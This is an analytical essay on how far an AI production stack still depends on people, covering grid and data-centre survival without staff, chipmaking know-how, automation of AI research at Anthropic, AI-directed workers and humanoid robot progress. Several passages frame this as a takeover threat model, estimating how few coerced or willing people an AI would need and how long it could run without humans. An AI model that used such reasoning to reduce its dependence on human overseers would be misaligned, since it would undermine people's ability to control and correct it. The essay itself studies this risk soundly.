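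Automatic controls handle ordinary fluctuations, so the grid would probably survive its first few minutes without people. It would run into trouble when something happened that required a decision. The most detailed estimate of how long the power would last is a light-hearted one, *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*. Una, an engineer with long experience of power-plant control rooms, wrote it in about 2004 to answer a reader's question for the newspaper column The Straight Dope.

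| Type of plant | If everyone vanished within hours | With some warning and a remaining crew |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many shut down within 12–18 hours | 45–60 days of fuel, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Natural gas | Pipelines keep their pressure for 1–3 days | Vulnerable, because few plants store gas |
| Nuclear | Perhaps a few days to a week | A year or more, until refuelling |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |

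The grid as a whole would fail sooner than most of its plants, because each failure puts more strain on the rest. Una guessed that scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours, and that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24. After a week, only a few isolated sites would still have electricity.

Coal supplied about half of American electricity when Una wrote and supplies much less now, so the exact hours are out of date. The blackout of August 2003 is better evidence. It shut down more than 265 power plants within a few hours, even though people were working to contain it. Operators isolated an area of western New York that still had nearly 6,000 megawatts and later used it to restart the rest of the grid. Without people to restart the grid, a failure that would otherwise be brief could be permanent.

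Data centres have backup generators, but these also need people. National Geographic reports that the diesel generators at places such as hospitals and military bases are usually designed to run for 24 hours or less, and that most would last no more than a day or two without anyone to refill the tanks and check the oil. Those at a large data centre may be better equipped and have more fuel, so they would run for longer. Cooling also stops when the power fails, and a server that keeps running without it typically overheats within minutes and switches itself off.

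Spare parts would be the next problem. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* describes how this might happen in a severe pandemic, when staff disappear over weeks instead of all at once. Utilities can't repair storm damage quickly enough, and small blackouts become more frequent. Eventually the power stations shut down, and there are too few staff to restart them. Phones, the internet, fuel extraction and transport then fail, so parts to repair the grid can't be delivered, and each system needs the others to recover.

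Worn-out chips would be the last problem to arise. If GPUs last about six years and a data centre has an even mix of ages, it loses about a sixth of them a year. A recently built data centre would lose fewer at first. An AI with a secure power supply and robots to maintain it could therefore run for several years after the last chip factory closed.

How many people an AI needs depends on how long it has to keep running. It needs power-station and grid operators to run for even a week, and over a decade it also needs the engineers at TSMC and ASML and everyone who supplies those companies.

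### Could outsiders restart a chip factory?

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind all the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. He says that thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. This is tacit knowledge, which workers gain through experience and have not written down. If eight billion people would struggle without it, an AI might struggle too.

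Soft Machines makes a similar argument about AI in manufacturing. The knowledge needed to build an advanced factory is not on the internet, so a language model trained on the internet doesn't have it. Much of it is in the heads of engineers who have built and run a factory. AI Impacts adds that engineers pass it on through apprenticeship and experience, and that other organisations have found it hard to copy.

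There is some evidence, however, that chipmaking know-how can be written down, taught and moved. Employees registered 656,387 trade secrets in TSMC's internal system between 2013 and 2025. Somebody has presumably described each registered secret, so much of what outsiders lack may be written down rather than tacit. An AI with access to TSMC's files would start with much more than the textbooks. Some of the skills are also quick to teach. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* puts entry-level technician courses at eight to ten weeks and a full qualification at two years, though these courses rely on people who already know the work. TSMC's factory in Arizona began volume production of 4-nanometre chips in late 2024, which shows that the know-how can move to another continent when the company that has it runs the new site.

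Cotra replied to Lee that companies would already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because automating the Taiwanese worker's tasks would be profitable. Cotra also said that AIs might become so good at learning that they could work out this knowledge for themselves by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first, and experimenting.

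The first reply seems stronger, because it lets the AIs learn while the experts are still there to correct them. TSMC is already combining generative AI with its production experts' knowledge to find faults faster. But the argument works only if someone has a reason to do the same at every step of the stack. Collier pointed out that there may be less incentive to train an AI for an obscure component far upstream than for a chip factory. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover most such cases, but whether they can depends on how well they handle unfamiliar work.

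The problem with the second reply is that the power could fail before an AI had learned to make chips. A wafer can take months to pass through a factory, and the Samsung engineer says that getting a leading-edge process to work well has historically taken one to two years, with experienced staff. A much cleverer learner would need fewer attempts, but each would still take time, and the factory would need electricity throughout. If the AI had not yet learned to run the grid, the power would fail before it finished its first batch. Trial and error could therefore help an AI prepare to do without people, but would work poorly if it lost them suddenly.

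### A list of 21 hurdles

The nearest thing to a published list of what an AI would have to master comes from Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, asked ChatGPT which technologies AIs and robots would need to survive without human help, and combined its answers with his own knowledge. The result was 21 items in five groups:

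- hardware, including self-repair, manufacturing, spare parts and self-replication
- energy and other resources
- recognition and sensing
- learning and adaptation
- communication and cooperation, including ethical judgement

Yamakawa then had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rate the difficulty of each item from 1 (solvable in a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). The chatbots rated every item for four situations: with full human support, with remote support, with no support on Earth, and with no support in space. In four of the five runs, the ratings rose as human support decreased. Ratings were especially high for self-replication, obtaining resources and developing ethics. Yamakawa concluded that complete independence would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology, and much less with human assistance.

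These numbers deserve very little weight. In the fifth run, which used Gemini, the order was reversed, and the AIs rated independence as easiest in space with nobody to help. Another Gemini run under similar conditions gave the usual order. Yamakawa treats the reversal as a possible insight about space, but it could just as well mean that the ratings are unstable. He does warn that it is hard to call such predictions highly credible.

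The list is more useful than the ratings, though some of it has little to do with survival. One item is judging by the ethical norms of human society, which would hardly matter to an AI if there were no humans. The list also covers abilities rather than the jobs and places that Cotra's map would show. We can know that an AI must obtain spare parts without knowing how many people now make and deliver them.

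### How far could the number fall?

Cotra wants to track how many people AI needs because, she says, it matters a great deal for takeover whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. An AI that still needed millions of people would need the cooperation of something like a whole society. Once it needed only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing people might be enough.

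Suppose, as an illustration, that today's AI needs 30 million workers, and that automating a given share of the work removes the same share of workers. At 99% automation, 300,000 people are left. At 99.9% there are 30,000, and at 99.99% there are 3,000, fewer than work at many large hospitals. The last two steps would reduce the number of people an AI had to control by a factor of 100, though they might look like minor improvements to people working in an industry that was already almost fully automated.

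Lee doubts that the number would fall so neatly, because the tasks that machines can't do are rare but spread over a huge number of places. In his example, a worker at a mine in Chile can't also crawl under a building in Ohio to connect a fibre-optic cable.

A system of 10,000 sites with 100 workers each would employ a million people. If machines take over 99% of the work, enough remains for one person per site, or 10,000 people. If they take over 99.99%, the remaining work would occupy only 100 people. But if each site still needs somebody nearby in case a machine gets stuck, the system still needs 10,000 people, most of whom have almost nothing to do. From then on, the number of people needed depends on how many sites there are and how quickly someone must arrive.

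Lee rejected the suggestion that millions of robots might need only thousands of people, but he did not know whether the true figure was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. His argument is persuasive for the economy as it is now organized, but a society of AIs might organize it differently. It could close most of the mines and keep large stocks from the rest, or fly a single repair crew between sites that can wait for repairs. It could also stop making the many products that only people want. Each of these changes would reduce the number of people needed, even if robots did not improve.

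Growth raises the number of people needed. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest, and then expand the whole system. In the 30-million illustration, a stack that was 99% automated would need 300,000 people at its current size but 3 million if it grew tenfold. TSMC has some of the most automated factories in the world, yet its workforce rose from about 84,000 in 2024 to more than 90,000 at the end of 2025. The number of people needed per AI can therefore fall quickly while the total hardly changes. For takeover, the smaller figure may matter more, since an AI trying to reduce its dependence on people could keep only part of the stack.

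In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring progress differently, by how much output would fall if the people were removed. In every major industry today, she says, it would fall by 100%. Tractors have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but without farmers the output would still be zero. She uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines could produce anything by themselves. At "parity", removing the AIs would do more damage than removing the people, and at "supremacy", removing the people would increase output.

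On this measure, a chip factory where no one handles the wafers is still at the starting point, because without people it would eventually stop. The number of workers it needs could fall from thousands to a dozen and the result would still be 100%. Cotra's thresholds are therefore a useful check on claims about automation, but they can't replace a headcount, because they would not show the long decline in required workers that comes before adequacy.

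A headcount would not be enough either, because the difficulty of getting 3,000 people to help depends on whether they can be replaced. If the AI can explain how to do every job and needs people only for manual work, almost any 3,000 will do, and it can replace anyone who refuses. If it needs 3,000 particular engineers in a dozen countries, it has to win over nearly all of them. AI Impacts argues that this would be significantly harder than persuading a small group that the AI had picked for itself. Lee also pointed out that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. An industry that needed so few workers might therefore soon replace them with robots.

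## When does an AI stop needing people to think for it?

In a headcount, a process engineer and someone who carries boxes each count as one worker, though the engineer mainly supplies thinking. Human thinking is worth treating as a separate input because AI systems might stop needing it well before they stop needing human physical labour.

AIs would have passed a cognitive threshold if the AI production stack could keep running and growing without any further ideas, corrections or decisions from people. People would still lift, carry and fit whatever the AIs asked them to. The AIs would have to design their own successors, run the firms that make their hardware, and solve problems that nobody had foreseen. Cotra's definition doesn't strictly require the successors to be better, but an AI limited to its present abilities might never produce the new science that she expects growth to require.

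Most of the measurements concern designing successors, because AI companies have been automating their own research and have begun to publish figures on it.

### How much of AI research can AI do?

Between August and October 2026, METR, the evaluation organisation where Cotra works, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic finding out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models.

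METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen before and after October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's finding that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor.)

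The figure varies widely with the method. Bot Mutiny lists alternative analyses with results from 1.1 to 2.9, and an estimate of 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which lacked the newest unreleased models, was 1.7. METR estimated about twice the historical rate for well-specified tasks, and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

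Anthropic's staff think the effect on their own work is much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little effort, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A company also doesn't speed up in proportion to its staff, because a researcher who writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the chips to run it.

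Outsiders can check only part of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought them right. One sceptic complained that the published version "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and other critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it relies on. The benchmark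 trend seems fairly solid, but the 80% figure is a guess that readers have little way of testing.

Even if METR is right on both counts, a speed-up does not show that Anthropic could manage without its researchers, because a company can double its pace and still be unable to continue without them. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting them, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. Staff also described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

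### The forecasts for 2027

METR's findings soon changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. The group forecasts when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather keep its AIs and fire every human researcher than have the world's best human researchers and no AIs. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect it in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Before METR's assessment, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of it before 2029.

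They convert METR's figures into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, and then estimate the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in software work per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
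| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-times speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it lets automation speed up the research that leads to more automation. But it has just failed badly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported almost unchanged forecasts and somewhat more confidence in them. Even the most aggressive version of the model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. The February date therefore comes from a small, extreme fraction of the model's runs, and its makers think the model was wrong but can't yet explain why. The agreement between the methods in the table is also weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them rely on data from one company. Still,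 the model underestimated progress, and the straight-line methods reach 2027 or 2028 without assuming any further acceleration.

A Superhuman AI Researcher would not quite meet the cognitive threshold. Its definition covers only AI research and compares AIs alone with people alone. That is close to what Cotra calls parity, so people might still add something useful. The group's second milestone, an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, is a closer match because such an AI could presumably run both a laboratory and a chemical supplier. The forecasters give this second milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

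### What people still decide

A new engineer at Anthropic might get a task, such as fixing a broken button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under load, and works out the method herself. The most senior people decide what the team should build. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses these levels to assess Claude, which by mid-2026 could usually work out the method once somebody had supplied the goal. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company adopted in May. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the system and very little explanation, and in about two hours it traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two or three days. This is a fair example of Claude solving an unforeseen problem, although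 a person had noticed the problem and decided that it mattered.

In a more ambitious test in April 2026, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and they still had to judge whether a high score was worth having. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

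Anthropic has tried to measure that kind of judgement too. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. This suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong.

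Anthropic argues that judgement may matter less than people like to think, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is persuasive as an argument about speed, since each person can steer far more work if Claude does 99% of it. It is a much weaker argument that AI will stop depending on people, because the AI would still need them for the last 1%. By September 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, according to figures reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from the company's figures and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027.

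Meanwhile, people have become a bottleneck. Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to reply, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Without that wait, the same sessions would take a fifth of the time if nothing else slowed the agents down. Some of this time is surely idle, since a person may leave a session open over lunch or run ten at once. But the delay still gives companies a strong reason to let agents continue without asking.

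A company might stop using human judgement before its AIs can do without it. Anthropic expects human review to become the limit on its progress if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. The company found that an automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer would have helped, but the result doesn't show how many of the bugs that people do catch it would miss. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how well people oversee its agents alongside how much of the research AI performs. Both figures are needed because a rise in the share of work that AI leads could mean either that the AI has become more capable or that people have stopped checking its work.

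People also learn on the job. An engineer who has worked with one furnace for five years knows how it behaves and is still learning more about it. A language model usually stops changing when its training ends, so whatever it discovers during a task is lost unless it keeps good notes or its developer trains it again. Notes can hold a great deal, and an AI can share them instantly with every copy of itself, but it has to recognise what is worth writing down and look it up at the right moment. The shop worker in San Francisco was making up for this weakness when she had to tell her forgetful AI manager what to do.

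### Can an AI run a firm?

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, but few of a manager's problems are well specified. Trials in which AI agents have run small businesses are therefore useful evidence, even though running a shop is very different from running a chip factory.

These agents' results are much less impressive than those from AI research. Anthropic's office shop largely stopped losing money and Luna's shop in San Francisco did not, but both agents needed staff to make up for their mistakes. Robots could not have prevented these failures, because the agents lacked judgement. Each request for leave that Luna approved may have looked reasonable, but a competent manager would have remembered the others and seen that nobody would be there to open the shop. Agents have done better with errands that can be described in a sentence, such as the beer run arranged through RentAHuman.

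A firm in the AI production stack would be harder to run than a shop, partly because mistakes take longer to show. A shopkeeper finds out the same morning if nobody has opened the shop, but a manager who orders the wrong lithography machine may not find out for most of a year, and by then many other decisions will depend on that order. But the office shop did better with stricter procedures, and a large manufacturer already has plenty of those, as well as far more money to spend on checking an agent's work. There seems to have been no comparable trial of an AI running a manufacturer, so forecasts that AIs will run the stack by 2028 rest mainly on trends in software and research.

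### Workers with cameras and earpieces

If AIs pass the threshold before capable robots are common, people will still have physical work to do. This is the stage of AI-directed human labour. Someone replacing a pump might point a camera at it, and the AI would say which valve to close first and check each bolt before moving on to the next step. *The industrial explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that ordinary phones could be used for this. The paper adds that the AI could use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and could coordinate large numbers of people on a complicated project by adjusting the plan as they worked.

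Forethought's researchers estimate that all this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains: workers who are twice as productive, organisations that are three times as productive, and twice as many manual workers. This gives 12, which they round to 10. They call their essay a rough research note, and each gain looks somewhat generous.

**More productive workers (2×).** American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. But the top wage is twice the bottom one and only a third more than the middle of the range. Some of the difference between workers comes from strength and practice, which an earpiece can't supply, and a worker on a production line can't go faster than the line. On the other hand, an AI might find better methods than any worker now uses.

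**Better-run organisations (3×).** Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Good management explains part of the gap, but top firms may also have newer machines, stronger brands and better staff. The estimate counts any advantage from better staff twice. Firms that are already the best in their fields, such as TSMC and ASML, also have less to gain, so the improvement would come mostly from their more ordinary suppliers.

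**More manual workers (2×).** Once AI does the office work, office workers could take up manual jobs. To double the manual workforce, one office worker would have to switch for every manual worker today. Those who switch would have to be fit enough and live near enough to be useful, and they would need tools and somewhere to work.

Shortages of equipment could cut the total further. A common rule of thumb in economics is that, with the same machinery, output rises with the amount of labour to the power of about 0.6. Twice as many workers, each doing twice as much, supply four times the labour, which multiplies output by about 2.3 (4^0.6). Multiplying by Forethought's factor of three for better organisation gives roughly 7. More cautious gains of 1.5, 2 and 1.5 give a little over 3. The machinery would not stay the same for long, since the workers could build more. Even a threefold rise would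 be enormous by historical standards and could help to build the robots that eventually replace the workers. But better direction gives a one-time gain, because there is a limit to how efficiently a person can work.

This stage could come before capable robots because the hardware for it already exists. Billions of people can do physical work, and a great many of them carry a phone with a camera and a microphone. A developer that has trained a sufficiently capable AI can run millions of copies straight away, whereas Forethought's researchers expect that even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions. They also think mental work is easier to automate, because documents and screen recordings show in detail how people do it, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. How fast the stage arrived would depend on regulation and on whether workers would accept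 a machine watching and instructing them all day.

For workers, the main change would be in what makes them useful. A technician at a chip factory today may have years of experience with particular machines. If the AI has all of that knowledge, a newcomer with an earpiece can do much of the same work on the first day. Workers would still need some skills of their own. An AI can tell a beginner where to weld, but a good weld takes practice, and a repair that depends on how tight something feels is hard to direct through a camera. Even so, if a worker left an AI-directed factory, it would lose mostly manual labor, and the AI could give the same instructions to the next person.

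## How close are robots to doing the physical work?

An AI that could direct every worker in a chip factory would still need the workers. To replace them, it would need machines that can carry, fit and repair things in places not set up for robots. Few machines can do this yet. According to Epoch AI, the large majority of industrial robots in use follow a script or have a person steering them remotely.

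People who follow robotics disagree about what robots still lack. Some think the bodies are already good enough and the control software can't make proper use of them. Others think intelligence won't make up for a hand that can't feel or an elbow that wears out in a week. The answer affects how soon robots could replace people, because a company can update the software on every robot it has sold within days, but upgrading their hardware would take much longer.

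### The case that control is the problem

Cotra leans towards the first view. She thinks cognitive ability is the bigger bottleneck for humanoid robots, and that it was for self-driving cars too. A car's steering and brakes worked well for decades before any software could use them safely.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) concludes from historical evidence that a machine can do skilled physical work if something competent controls it. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. They have also built undersea structures with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery through machines. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but somebody had to program every movement in advance, which was expensive. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have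 two rigid fingers, and Binder thinks robot hands are already better than those. The comparison is a little generous to robots, since many amputees have a second hand to help.

Binder also argues that an AI able to do every remote job could operate a robot, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already demand spatial reasoning and physical prediction. This step seems less secure, because a robot can't undo dropping a plate the way an animator can redraw a bad frame. The models that now write most of their developers' code still can't load a washing machine, though Binder could fairly reply that they can't do every remote job either.

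The history suggests that having a skilled person operate the robot remotely could settle the dispute for any one task. If the person succeeds, the robot's body is good enough and the problem is the software. Robot companies run a version of this test whenever they train by demonstration. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of challenge tasks says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using cameras, without force sensing.

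### The case that bodies are the problem

The first of Lee's two objections is about hands. He points out that dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it is hard because it takes exactly the right amount of force. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions.

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT, has made a well-known version of this argument. According to Collier's summary in the debate, engineers lack even the sensors to record the touch signals that guide human hands, so they have no touch data to train robots on. Brooks also doubts that language models will help. In a magazine article excerpted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, Samuel Greengard quotes him as saying that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics.

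The key and the peanut butter count against the strongest form of this objection. A robot may not need human touch, just as a driverless car can make up for its cameras' weaknesses with lidar and radar. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of human ones. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Binder suggests fixing tools directly to a robot's arm so that it doesn't have to grip them.

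Lee's second objection, about stamina, is harder to answer. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. A human body can work for 10, 20 or 30 years in a wide range of conditions, and it can heal injuries such as a cut finger. Lee compares this to flight, where engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some ways but have no idea how to build one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

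Binder's examples don't answer this objection. People used remote manipulators where nobody could safely go, so they could accept high costs and keep technicians on hand for repairs. They didn't have to show that the machines could do a labourer's job for years for no more than a labourer's wage.

### Same body, different software

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, came close to isolating the effect of control. The firm put nine language models in charge of a simulated G1, a child-sized humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, and tested them on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs at a task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each with a different room, layout and lighting.

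The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. In every navigation attempt, all nine models walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no laundry attempt ended with anything in the washing machine.

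Laurente-Ticong adds in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers around it. In an extra experiment, the testers warned the models that a dish was fragile, but seven of the nine still broke it at least once.

Since every model had the same body, the differences between their scores must come from control. With partial credit, scores ranged widely, from 29.1 to 71.0, and the version of Astra that OpenAI released in September got only 46.1. A small experiment with real robot arms, also reported by Laurente-Ticong, gave a similar result. A group called Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright, and it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. Without changing the arms or the model, Robocurve then gave Astra better tools for setting the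 arms' speed and sending several commands at once. Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

The laundry result is more ambiguous. Artificial Analysis reports no comparison with a human operator, so it is unclear whether a skilled person could have loaded the machine using the G1's three-fingered hands. The test also can't resolve Lee's objection about stamina, because a simulated robot never wears out.

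Language models still have limits as robot controllers. Astra pauses for seconds at a time to plan its next movement and is far too large to run on board a robot, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. When Anthropic tested language models in July, they mostly failed at controlling the joints directly but did much better when supervising a controller trained for the purpose. That division of labour may last, as Google DeepMind (2026) has released one model that plans tasks lasting several minutes and another, small enough to run on the robot, that can adapt to a completely new body with a few hours of data.

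Robot control has improved very fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the odds that the best system beats an older robot-control model, π0. Those odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. But a system can beat π0 in nearly every comparison and still be bad at the job, so the odds don't measure how useful robots are. A more direct measure, the share of benchmark tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time, rose from 25% to 43% in the same three months. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are still slow.

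Such rankings also depend on which tasks the benchmark includes. Astra briefly led one benchmark of 42 simulated tasks because it excelled at those that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra struggled with precise movements. With a few more precision tasks in the benchmark, it might not have ranked first. Precision has since improved too. Playground found no measurable progress on it in the year to August, then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds by late November.

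### From 96% to a mine

The most impressive recent result on a real production line comes from Google DeepMind. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. DeepMind tested it on Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, at working Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them into trays in the order each vehicle needed. *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (Infobae, 2026) reports that it succeeded 96% of the time and that DeepMind calls the test a pilot. The article doesn't give the number of attempts or say how long the robot worked without help, so the figure doesn't show that the robot can work for long periods unaided.

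The result is still a big improvement on what DeepMind had reported for its previous model in July, although the tasks were different. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists these success rates:

| Task | Equipment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | Apollo, five-fingered hands | 92% |
| Pick things up from a shelf | Apollo, whole body | 76.3% |
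| Pick up and place objects | Two arms with simple grippers | 74.2% |
| Pick things up from the floor | Apollo, whole body | 45.7% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | Apollo, five-fingered hands | 44% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Apollo, five-fingered hands | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | Apollo, five-fingered hands | 32% |

The same hand succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in. It could clearly grip and turn a bulb, but screwing one in also requires lining up the thread, which people do largely by feel. The results don't settle the dispute about hands, because Cotra could attribute the lower success rate to poor control and Brooks could attribute it to a poor sense of touch.

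A 96% success rate on each step is too low for long jobs, because errors build up. Suppose a tray holds ten brackets, the robot gets each one right 96% of the time, and the errors are independent. The robot would then fill 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, of trays correctly. At the same rate, it would complete about 13% of jobs with 50 steps and under 2% of jobs with 100. To complete a 100-step job 99 times out of 100, it could fail at only about one step in 10,000.

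This is too pessimistic for a robot that notices its mistakes. If the robot can try each step a second time with the same chance of success, it fails at 0.04², or 0.16%, of steps and completes 85% of 100-step jobs. With a third try it completes 99%. But trying again works only if the first attempt did no damage and the second doesn't fail for the same reason. A robot can recover from dropping a bracket but not from breaking a dish, and if a bracket is wedged out of the camera's sight, the next attempt will probably fail too. Infobae reports that the Mercedes robot corrected gaps in the trays by itself, so the 96% may already include some second attempts.

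A person has to deal with each remaining failure. If the robot handled a bracket every 30 seconds (an assumed speed) and failed on 4% of them, someone would have to step in about every 12 minutes. If it failed on one in 10,000, it would run for about three and a half days between visits, and one person could look after a whole hall of robots. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

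A mine would be much harder for robots than a production line because the work varies so much. Apptronik's chief executive said in a statement, reported by Infobae, that the models improved greatly at sorting brackets, a single task, with a few weeks of extra training. A mining crew may have to free a jammed crusher one day and replace a torn conveyor belt the next, in dust and bad weather, and nobody can spend weeks training a robot for each of these jobs. Mining robots would need both the highest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do many different things, but Parada told reporters that developers have to choose between the two.

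### Prices, numbers and breakdowns

Humanoid robots have become much cheaper. Unitree's average price fell from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. Part of the fall may come from selling more small models, such as the G1, which Binder puts at around $13,500. Tesla's widely quoted $20,000 for its full-size Optimus is a target price.

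Production of humanoid robots is still small. In the debate, Cotra put it at thousands or tens of thousands, and used 10,000 a year as a working figure. Shipments are also a poor measure of how much work robots do. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) describes Unitree as the leader of the humanoid market, but says its G1 robots began to enter viable deployments only this year.

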